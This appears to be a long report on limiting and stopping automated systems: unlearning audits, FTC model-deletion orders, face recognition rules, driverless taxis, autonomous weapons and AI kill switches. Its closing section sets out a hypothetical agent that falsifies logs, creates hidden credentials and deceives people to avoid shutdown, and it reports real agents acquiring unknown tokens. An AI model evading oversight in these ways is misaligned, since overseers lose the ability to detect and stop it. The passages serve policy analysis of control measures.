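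A training log does not prove that a model was trained without a particular record. An auditor could check the log by repeating each step and confirming that the listed batch leads to the next saved version of the model. But a company that wanted to avoid retraining could replace the batches containing the record, in the log, with others that have nearly the same effect. Thudi and colleagues showed on a small model for recognising handwritten digits that the substitutes could match the original steps to within about one part in a million, a difference that an auditor might attribute to ordinary variation between computers. The company could then leave the model unchanged and claim that it had unlearned the record.

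This argument is strongest for ordinary records, which resemble many others. If substitutes can reproduce a record's effect, the model probably reveals little about that record in particular, as Thudi and colleagues suggest. Substitutes are much harder to imagine for a record that gives one patient's name, address and diagnosis. Extracting those details from the model would still show that the company's claim was false. Thudi and colleagues also expect stricter checks of logs to catch some substitutions, though better forgeries would probably follow.

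They conclude that an auditor has to examine the procedure as well as the model. The company would need to use an unlearning method with known properties and provide evidence that it ran that method on the data it claims. *Machine Unlearning: Solutions and Challenges* (2023), a survey of the field, suggests that this evidence could come from cryptographic proofs, which let an outsider confirm a calculation without repeating it, or from trusted computing, in which secure hardware certifies which software it is running. Both are still expensive or immature for large models.

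Proof of the calculation would still not be enough, because a company could run the steps correctly on batches it had chosen as substitutes. The auditor would also need to know where the data came from and how the company chose each batch. To prevent substitution, the auditor could set the random order of the remaining records before retraining begins. Sharding would reduce the auditor's work, since only the retraining of the affected shards would have to be followed.

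### Orders to delete the whole model

A regulator can avoid these difficulties by ordering a company to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did so in 2019, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Its order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, covered any algorithms that came even partly from data the company had illegally collected from Facebook users.

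The best-known case is Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored people's photos. The company told users that deactivating an account would permanently delete their photos, but it kept them until at least October 2019, according to the FTC. It also used customers' photos to develop face recognition. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and face data it had derived from users' photos without their consent. It also had 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with the illegally collected data (its "Affected Work Product"). According to a summary by the law firm Weil, the final order requires the company to get consent before using biometric data to develop new models.

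In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the companies had collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The companies had to delete the data unless parents agreed to let them keep it, destroy any models or algorithms they had built with it, and pay a $1.5 million penalty. The order also barred them from keeping a child's data for more than a year after the child last used the app.

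The 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid followed complaints that its face recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms it had developed from them, and to tell third parties that had received the images to do the same. Without such an instruction, an order to delete a model does not affect copies that others hold.

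The FTC checked compliance mainly through the companies' own statements. Everalbum had to confirm the deletions under penalty of perjury and, after one year, file a compliance report that the FTC promised to publish, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. WW also had to report under oath, and Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify compliance every year. The FTC can demand documents and interview staff, and a false statement carries serious penalties. But no outsider had to search the companies' servers for surviving copies or check whether a later model was built from a deleted one.

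These orders concerned fairly small, specialised models. Deleting a general-purpose language model because part of its training data was unlawful would destroy far more value and affect many more users, so a regulator would probably need a much stronger case. The "in whole or in part" wording applies however little the data contributed to the model.

The FTC still has the power to seek such orders but seems less inclined to use it. Law360 reported in spring 2026 that deletion of data and algorithms had been a common remedy under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025. The FTC's settlement that spring with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas required no deletion of data or algorithms. Commissioner Mark Meador said on the same day that all options remained available but that a remedy had to "actually solve the problem". In June 2026 the FTC did order an education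 company to delete unnecessary data after a breach affecting more than 10.1 million students. However, the summary in Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) does not mention models.

Older orders normally remain in force for years, but the FTC can reopen them. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying that the case unduly burdened AI innovation (Ensor and Feldman, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*, 2026). That order did not involve deleting a model, but a company ordered to delete one could try the same argument.

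## Limits of place, time and people: face recognition, vehicles and weapons

A scope limit lets a system keep running within a boundary, while an order to delete a model ends every use of it. Whether the limit works depends on who sets the boundary, what detects that the system has crossed it, and what happens then. These differ widely between police face recognition, driverless taxis and autonomous weapons.

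| Setting | Who draws the boundary | What detects a crossing | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live police face recognition in the EU | National law, then a judge or independent authority for each use | Police notices to two regulators; annual reports | Use stops; police delete the data if the authority refuses permission |
| Live police face recognition in London | A senior police officer, within national guidance | Published deployment records, complaints and lawsuits | Nothing automatic; a court can rule the use unlawful |
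| Driverless taxis in California | The company, with permits from two state agencies | The car's map and sensors, and remote staff | The car pulls over or stops; the state can suspend the permit |
| Autonomous weapons in the US | A commander, within the defence department's policy | The weapon's own sensors and its operator | The weapon breaks off or waits for the operator |

### Live face recognition under the AI Act

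Face recognition software converts an image of a face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with stored templates. In a live system, cameras scan everyone who walks past, and the software alerts officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act has banned police from using live systems in public places, with three exceptions.

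The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only when a system identifies people at a distance, in real time, in a place open to the public, and for law enforcement. The ban does not cover unlocking a phone with a face, because the phone only verifies that the user is its owner. It also does not cover a shop that scans for known thieves on its own behalf, although other rules apply to the shop. A privately owned shopping centre counts as a place open to the public, and police cannot avoid the ban by adding a short delay to a live system.

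The exceptions allow live use only where it is strictly necessary for one of these aims:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

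Articles 5(2) to 5(7) then set out what has to happen before, during and after each use:

1. The member state passes a law that permits live use, for some or all of the three aims, and notifies the Commission of it. It may also set stricter rules than the Act.
2. The police force assesses the effect on fundamental rights and registers the system in an EU database. In an urgent case it may register afterwards.
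3. A judge, or an independent authority whose decision is binding, authorises the particular use. The European Commission's *Recital 35* calls for an "express and specific" authorisation each time, so a general permit for the year would not be enough.
4. The police use the system only to confirm the identity of the people they are looking for, and only for the period, area and group of people that are strictly necessary.
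5. The police notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. Those authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes the totals.

Suppose someone abducts a child at a railway station. A judge could authorise live recognition at that station and the next three on the line for twelve hours, with only the child and the suspected abductor on the watchlist. An officer who added 500 people with unpaid fines would exceed the limit on people, even if the police used the cameras only at those four stations and switched them off within twelve hours.

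If the police cannot wait for a decision, they may start without one, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results, according to the text of Article 5(3) reproduced by Prighter, a compliance firm. The Act sets no deadline for the decision itself, so a slow authority could let an unlawful operation run for days unless national law adds one. Deleting the data also does not undo any stops the police have already made in the street.

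Article 5(3) prohibits any decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, such as an arrest, if it is based only on the system's output. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that two trained people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But this requirement comes from Article 14, one of the postponed high-risk duties, and national law may waive the second confirmation for police use if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

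The main weakness of these rules is that regulators rely mainly on the police to report their own use of face recognition. A force that failed to notify them might go unnoticed unless its officers relied on the match in court. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million for banned practices, but each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined at all.

### National laws and recorded footage

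The ban has no exceptions in a member state that has not passed an authorising law. Police at Prague's main airport had used live face recognition since 2018 and switched it off in August 2025, according to the Czech digital rights group Iuridicum Remedium, which had campaigned against it. The German state of Hesse did pass a law. Since July 2025 its police have used live face recognition around Frankfurt's main station to look for missing people, victims of serious crimes and people who pose a terrorist threat, and a judge has to order each search.

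Ireland and Denmark are largely outside these rules. Unlike most of the Act, the ban on live police identification is based on the EU's power over data protection, according to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Both countries have opt-outs from EU policing rules adopted under that power.

In spring 2025 Hungary's parliament outlawed Pride marches and extended police face recognition to all petty offences, including attending a banned march. Rights groups argued that this breached Article 5, since Annex II lists no petty offences. Part of the dispute was about how soon police compare photographs with a database. The ban on live identification does not apply if they do it the day after a march, but it probably does if they do it within minutes. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not penalise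 them.

Article 26(10) sets looser rules for searches of recorded footage. When police use face recognition to search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the first identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, so an officer with a clear image of a burglar could run it through the police database without authorisation. The article forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. If the authority refuses permission, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

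Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) compares the rules for real-time and later searches under the subtitle "Much ado about nothing?". The doubt is reasonable, because the same cameras can supply both kinds of search, and a police force that waits until the next morning has far fewer conditions to meet. Waiting prevents officers from using the footage to pick someone out of a crowd while it is still gathered, but does little to prevent them from recording who attended a demonstration. Article 26(10) is also postponed, and may not apply until August 2030 to systems that police already have.

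### Face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live facial recognition far more heavily than the AI Act would allow. The Met's *Live Facial Recognition* describes the technology as a real-time aid for finding people on a watchlist. According to its annual report, the Met scanned just over 3.1 million faces in 203 deployments in the year to September 2025. These deployments led to about 2,000 alerts and 962 arrests. Ten of the alerts wrongly matched someone to a person on the watchlist.

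Until recently the Met worked mainly from vans parked in one place for a few hours. It then tried remotely monitored cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed these cameras in six months and that the police made 173 arrests. The Met planned to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail if it cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals.

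The Met sets its own limits on each deployment, without a judge's involvement. An officer of at least superintendent rank normally authorises the deployment and decides its place, hours and watchlist, which can contain thousands of people. The officer has to follow national guidance, which became stricter after the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in 2020. The court found that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Under the AI Act, a judge sets those limits on people and place.

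The Met's deletion periods are more precise than the AI Act's. The software immediately deletes the template of any passer-by who does not trigger an alert. Staff delete the watchlist within 24 hours of the deployment ending, and data from alerts within 31 days unless they need them as evidence or for a complaint. These periods also restrict secondary use, because police cannot search last month's crowd for a new suspect if they no longer have the templates. The periods do not cover ordinary CCTV recordings of the same street, which officers can search later.

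Parliament has never passed an act specifically on live face recognition. The police rely on their general powers and on data protection, human rights and equality law. The Home Office consulted on a dedicated legal framework from December 2025 to February 2026. In June 2026 the campaign group Big Brother Watch was still urging the Met to stop using it until Parliament had legislated, according to SC Media. New legislation could require outside authorisation, but it may change little in practice if it doesn't limit the size of watchlists.

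### How errors grow with hours and area

The number of false alerts a police force should expect is the number of faces it scans multiplied by the false-alert rate:

false alerts = faces scanned × false-alert rate

The Met's rate in the year to September 2025 was ten in 3.1 million, or about one in 310,000. An average deployment scanned about 15,500 faces. The table shows what happens if the police extend the hours and the area. The last column uses a much higher rate of one in 6,000, which the National Physical Laboratory measured in 2023. It tested the Met's software with a watchlist of 10,000 people, at a less strict setting than the Met has since used.

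| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts at 1 in 310,000 | False alerts at 1 in 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average deployment | 15,500 | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Twice the hours | 31,000 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| Twice the hours at ten similar sites | 310,000 | 1 | 52 |
| The same ten sites every day for a year | 113 million | 365 | About 18,900 |

At the Met's rate, one van would wrongly flag someone about once in 20 deployments. Ten sites, each running one deployment a day with equally accurate software, would do so about every two days. Limiting hours or area therefore reduces the number of errors even if the technology doesn't improve.

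A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because each extra face is another chance of an accidental match. The National Physical Laboratory found a false alert rate of about one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000, roughly a tenth of the rate with 10,000. The AI Act's limit on which people can be searched for therefore reduces mistakes as well as intrusion. A search for one child and one suspect would produce very few false alerts, even at a busy station.

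A trial on London's railways gives a rough check on the Met's figure. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the British Transport Police, a separate force, scanned more than 500,000 faces and had one false match. At the Met's rate, there would have been one or two. But both results involve very few errors. With only ten false alerts, the Met's true rate could plausibly be from about one in 170,000 to one in 650,000.

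The rail trial cost £320,000 and did not lead directly to any arrests. In Croydon the Met made about one arrest for every 2,700 people who passed its cameras. At that rate, the railway police would have made more than 180 arrests. Errors increase with the number of faces scanned, but benefits depend on whether people on the watchlist pass the cameras. If the police extend the hours to quieter times, or add places where few wanted people go, errors will increase without a matching increase in arrests.

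Average error rates also don't show who is wrongly matched. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely, but even if 40% of the people scanned were Black, random errors would produce eight or more such cases out of ten only about 1% of the time. The make-up of the watchlist could explain part of the difference. Some false alerts lead only to a short conversation, but others have more serious consequences. In February 2024 the Met's cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, who was on his way home from volunteering with a group that works against knife crime. Officers held him for about 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints.

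### The operational design domain

Carmakers limit the scope of automated vehicles by designing them to drive themselves only in certain conditions, called the operational design domain. The standard definition, from the engineering body SAE International, covers the type of road, the area, the time of day, the weather and the traffic. A system that drives only on mapped city streets, below a certain speed and not in heavy fog has a narrow domain. SAE's highest level of automation, level 5, has no such limits, and no company sells a vehicle that reaches it.

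In California, the company proposes the domain and the state approves it. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permit to drive without a person at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received its first permit for paid driverless rides in June 2022. It could carry passengers only in part of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the commission allowed it to operate throughout the city at all hours.

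California has required companies to certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the approved domain, but some parts of a domain are much easier to enforce than others. Route-planning software can reject a trip that would leave the approved area or run past the permitted hour, just as an access token can block an AI agent from opening the wrong file. Weather limits are harder to enforce because fog thickens gradually and impairs the sensors that have to detect it. Unusual events can also happen within the permitted area and hours.

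When an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue a trip, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE describes as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. In a level 3 car, the system first prompts the driver to take over. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so its system has to choose between stopping in its lane, pulling over and driving on to a safer place. The right choice depends on the vehicle's surroundings, but the software's failure to interpret those surroundings may be the reason the vehicle is stopping.

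### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, which was its normal way of reaching a minimal risk condition after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet at under eight miles per hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

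Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The mechanism for reaching a safe state then worked as designed and started moving the taxi out of the traffic. That is usually sensible after a side impact, but here the taxi should have stayed where it was. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a collision.

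The case also exposed a weakness in how regulators learn of failures. Cruise's staff met state officials the day after the accident and tried to show them the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and the staff did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise also hired, reported this in January 2024. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety regulator for incomplete reports, and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge that it had filed a false one. That December, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

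The permit was an effective sanction because Cruise could not operate without it, but it depended on evidence held by the company. Oversight of American licence-plate readers has the same weakness, because the police keep the log of their own searches. After a serious road accident, though, there are at least witnesses, an injured person and often footage from other cameras.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

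Two years later, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights over a large part of the city. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

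Waymo explained a few days later that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as California law requires of human drivers. Its cars drove through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But in some situations a car sends a request for a remote employee to confirm its interpretation of the scene, and waits for a reply. The power cut led to so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars that might have waited a few seconds waited much longer.

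Suppose 500 cars each need one confirmation every ten minutes, and ten employees can each answer one request a minute. The cars send 50 requests a minute and the employees answer ten, so the queue initially grows by 40 a minute. On a normal day, when each car sends one request every two hours, the same employees can easily keep up. Rules for one car can therefore look safe in testing but fail when a single event affects the whole fleet.

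Stopping was probably the right choice for some individual cars, since a car that is unsure whether a junction is clear should not enter it. The harm came from the combined effect of hundreds of such decisions in an emergency, when fire engines and ambulances needed the roads. Waymo responded by revising its emergency procedures and by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes the cars less likely to block a junction, but it relies more on the software's judgement.

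A California law passed in 2024, AB 1777, also lets emergency services tell a company to keep its driverless vehicles out of an area temporarily. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The state set July 2026 as the starting date. The rule is well suited to a fire on one street, but it would work less well in a citywide power cut, because cars already waiting for help cannot easily leave.

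### Time and area limits on weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. The commander who activates it does not choose the individual target, so the limits on where and for how long it searches largely determine what it may hit. Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase does not specify how much judgement is appropriate.

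The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operators, but it does not set a maximum number of hours or square kilometres. If the weapon cannot stay within these limits, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. The directive also requires clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

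Area and duration affect errors here much as they do in face recognition. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres per hour and searches a strip two kilometres wide covers 100 square kilometres in half an hour and 400 in two hours. If each 100 square kilometres contains one civilian lorry that the software could mistake for a missile launcher, the longer flight puts four lorries at risk instead of one. The situation on the ground also has more time to change after the commander's decision, so a road that was empty at launch may be full of refugees two hours later.

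A timer or a small fuel tank can enforce the limit on duration. A limit on area normally depends on satellite navigation, and the requirement to ask an operator depends on a radio link. An enemy can jam both, and can also falsify the navigation signals. A weapon that loses both should break off its attack, but the armed forces have a reason to prefer weapons that keep working under jamming, since this ability is one of the main military arguments for autonomy.

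The directive is an internal policy, so the defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. Congress has required the department to notify it of changes. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Nobody outside the department can check whether a particular weapon stayed within its area unless the attack leaves evidence on the ground.

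States have agreed to stricter limits on an older weapon. A 1996 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery can remain active. At least 90% of them must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. A government can test a batch of mines against these figures, but no comparable figures exist for autonomous weapons.

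### The Red Cross proposals and the UN draft

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for binding limits on the duration, area and scale of autonomous attacks. In August, the ICRC (2026) urged states to add two rules to a draft UN text. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. The second would limit other autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radar stations. This would bar them from attacking a school in which soldiers have set up a command post, because the school is a military objective only through its use.

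The rules make practical sense because a tank remains a military object from one hour to the next, and sensors can recognise its shape fairly well. A person's status can change within seconds, when a soldier surrenders or is wounded, and a farmer with a rifle may not be a fighter. The drawback is that autonomous weapons could no longer attack the pickup trucks and ordinary houses from which many forces now fight. Russia opposes any new restrictions. Its delegate argued, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that such weapons can significantly reduce the harm of their use. That may be true of some of them, but a limit on target types would still let states use autonomy where it is most accurate.

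The ICRC was adding to work that a UN group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS, had been doing since 2024. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the group had already concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The group's draft of December 2025, *Rolling text*, developed this into a list of measures. The table compares these measures with the other two sets of limits.

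| Question | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long? | As the commander intends | Binding limit, no figure | Limited, no figure |
| Where? | As the commander intends | Binding limit, no figure | Within a defined perimeter |
| Against what? | No ban on targeting people | Never people; only military objectives by nature | Limited types of target; only military objects |
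| How does it stop? | It ends the engagement or waits for the operator | Human supervision and timely deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism |

The draft also called on states to ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during an operation. Without that measure the other limits would mean little, because the weapon could change them itself. But most of the measures on the list were worded only as things states "should" do.

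The group changed the text considerably before it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also thought the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but still found it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), had welcomed the version under discussion a few days earlier.

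One change was to the definition of a weapon, from a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components in the December draft to a combination "operating together" in the September report. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the new wording could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere confirms it and a third machine fires. The parts may change from one attack to the next. This makes a limit on area harder to define, since a perimeter around the launcher would not restrict a sensor 50 kilometres away. But the broad wording would also stop a state from avoiding the rules simply by dividing a weapon among several machines.

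### The November 2026 review conference

The 128 parties to the weapons convention met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, kept the meeting from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate.

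On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. States will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference called the decision a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Max Tegmark, founder of the campaign group Future of Life Institute, complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

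States disagree about whether the existing laws of war are enough to govern autonomous weapons. Russia holds that they are and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Existing law forbids attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it sets no limit on how long an autonomous search may last. Two armies could therefore both claim to comply, one with a limit of ten minutes and the other with ten hours. Voluntary norms might narrow this difference sooner than a treaty because the powers that build most of these weapons are more likely to accept them, though nobody could enforce them.

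Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, a step Russia has called counterproductive. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the consensus rule had fallen short. Most states joined the landmine treaty, but the United States and Russia did not, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

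## How a running AI system is stopped

A hosted AI model runs on many machines at once, unlike a mine, which a timer can disarm because it is a single device. The provider keeps the model on its own or rented servers, where thousands of chips may be running copies of it, and customers reach it over the internet. Routing software sends each request to whichever copy has capacity. If a copy fails, the software usually starts another, because providers build their services to survive faults. Unplugging one server would therefore stop very little. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) concludes that there is "no single plug to pull".

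Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that stopping a model in one known place can be as simple as unplugging a cable, but that stopping it worldwide would be almost impossible. According to DW, the "kill switch" in a proposed American law would require a company to disable or throttle several technical processes, rather than turn the system off with a physical switch.

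### Levels of intervention

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which somebody can intervene, from the chips and buildings a system needs to the software through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control over the stop, which may not be the model's developer. The table applies this framework to a hosted model. Several of the reasons for failure come from *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University.

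| Level | Who controls it | What else stops | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session or account | The provider, or a business customer for its own users | Other work on the same account | The user opens another account, or an agent has credentials nobody knows about |
| A capability | The provider | Harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones | Users find wording that gets past the filter |
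| A model version | The provider and each cloud company that offers it | Every product built on that version | Copies are running on hardware the provider does not control |
| The provider's servers | The provider, or the company it rents them from | Other models and services on the same machines | Software restarts the model elsewhere |
| The network | Data centre operators, internet carriers and exchanges | Other customers who share the connection | One missed route keeps the system online |
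| The data centre | The company that operates the building | Every other tenant's computers | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has been hacked |
| The power supply | The utility and the grid operator | Everything else on the same supply | Backup generators start |

The order from narrow to broad is approximate, because most levels allow both small and large interventions. A network operator can block one address or thousands, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

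The main difficulty in stopping an AI agent by cutting off its access is finding every account and credential it can use. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt a request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs, such as access tokens. The company told customers that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this can be true only for credentials the product controls. Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents have acquired and used tokens and accounts that their operators did not know about.

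A provider usually blocks a capability with classifiers, like those that enforce its usage policy, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. How strictly the provider sets the classifiers determines which other requests they block. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still be far from anything dangerous. The biology classifier also blocked too much legitimate work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic rewrote that classifier's rules over several weeks to spell out which harmless uses are exempt.

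Withdrawing a model version is simpler to define, but it affects people who may not know they depend on that version. If an AI scribe sends its transcripts to the withdrawn version, every hospital that uses the scribe stops getting summaries, unless the scribe's supplier has prepared a second model.

Before switching off the servers that run a model, the provider must stop its routing software from starting replacement copies, which it normally does to keep the service reliable. Cutting the network avoids this problem, but the software keeps running inside the building and can continue any work that doesn't need a connection. Engineers who normally control the servers remotely may also lose access, in which case somebody has to go there to confirm what is still running.

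### The Brown University ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control as a ladder with six rungs. Responders move down the list as each measure fails:

1. The developer or deployer detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from the network or revokes its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
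4. The data centre operator shuts down the facility.
5. Authorities compel internet carriers, exchanges and data centre operators to cut the network connection.
6. The utility, grid operator or government cuts off the electricity.

One hypothetical example is an agent for commercial cyber operations. A mid-sized firm builds it by adapting a licensed model and runs it on rented machines in a colocation centre, a building where many companies keep their servers. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring detects nothing unusual. Revoking the agent's known credentials doesn't stop it because it has created others that nobody has listed. The licensed model's developer cannot shut the agent down because the licence gives the developer no control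 over the adapted agent or the machines.

The company running the data center can switch off the right machines, provided that somebody has identified them and persuaded it to act. A court order could overcome a refusal, but it would take time. Compelling internet carriers to act would mean reaching many private companies under laws that are untested or poorly suited to the purpose.

The six escalating measures can fail for four reasons before anyone cuts the power: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the agent has compromised the monitoring or shutdown systems, or people cannot agree quickly enough that control has been lost. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable agent could cause all four, for instance by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown. The measures are therefore less independent than they appear. An agent that falsifies the logs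 defeats the first measure and delays all the later ones, because people don't order a shutdown until they detect a problem.

The argument applies to a middle range of cases, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware. In a worse emergency, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. If an agent could copy itself to other computers faster than people could find it and issue an order, cutting the power in one building would probably not stop it.

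### Cutting the electricity

A utility that cut off a data centre's grid supply to stop an AI system should expect the data centre to keep running, because data centres are among the buildings best prepared for a power cut. When the grid supply fails, batteries immediately take over and keep the servers running while generators start, and the generators can run for as long as they have fuel. Colgan and colleagues found that on-site backup power, working as intended, had kept data centres running in two recent events that severed their grid connection.

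The American government already relies on data centres' ability to run without grid power. In July 2026 the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their backup generators during a heatwave, to leave more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). To stop the servers, officials would have to cut the grid supply and also disable the generators and batteries, which normally means entering the building. Anyone who can get in could switch off the relevant servers directly and leave the other tenants' servers running.

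Some data centres no longer need the grid. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants in US* (2026) reports that gas plants built at data centres have 4.9 gigawatts of capacity in operation and 15.8 gigawatts under construction. Developers have announced more than 115 gigawatts in total, though most of those projects are still only plans. They are building their own plants mainly to avoid waiting up to a decade for a grid connection. A utility cannot cut the power to a site that generates all its own electricity, so authorities would have to stop the gas supply or the plant itself.

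In the United States, the law is a further obstacle to cutting the power. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules were not written for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Cutting the power is at best a weak backstop, and a plan to stop an AI system should not depend on it.

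### Graded intervention

Most incidents don't justify switching off a building. Under graded intervention, a provider prepares several measures of rising severity and starts with the mildest one that will stop the harm. For a hospital scribe with a faulty update, they might be:

- **Throttle:** the supplier caps how many consultations the scribe can process each hour, which slows the harm and gives staff time to check each note.
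- **Restrict:** it turns off automatic summaries but leaves transcription running, or limits the scribe to clinics where the fault does not matter.
- **Suspend:** it stops the scribe everywhere for the time being and keeps the accounts, settings and data so that it can resume.
- **Return to an earlier version:** it sends requests to the model that was in use before the update.
- **Shut down:** it ends the service and stops every running copy.

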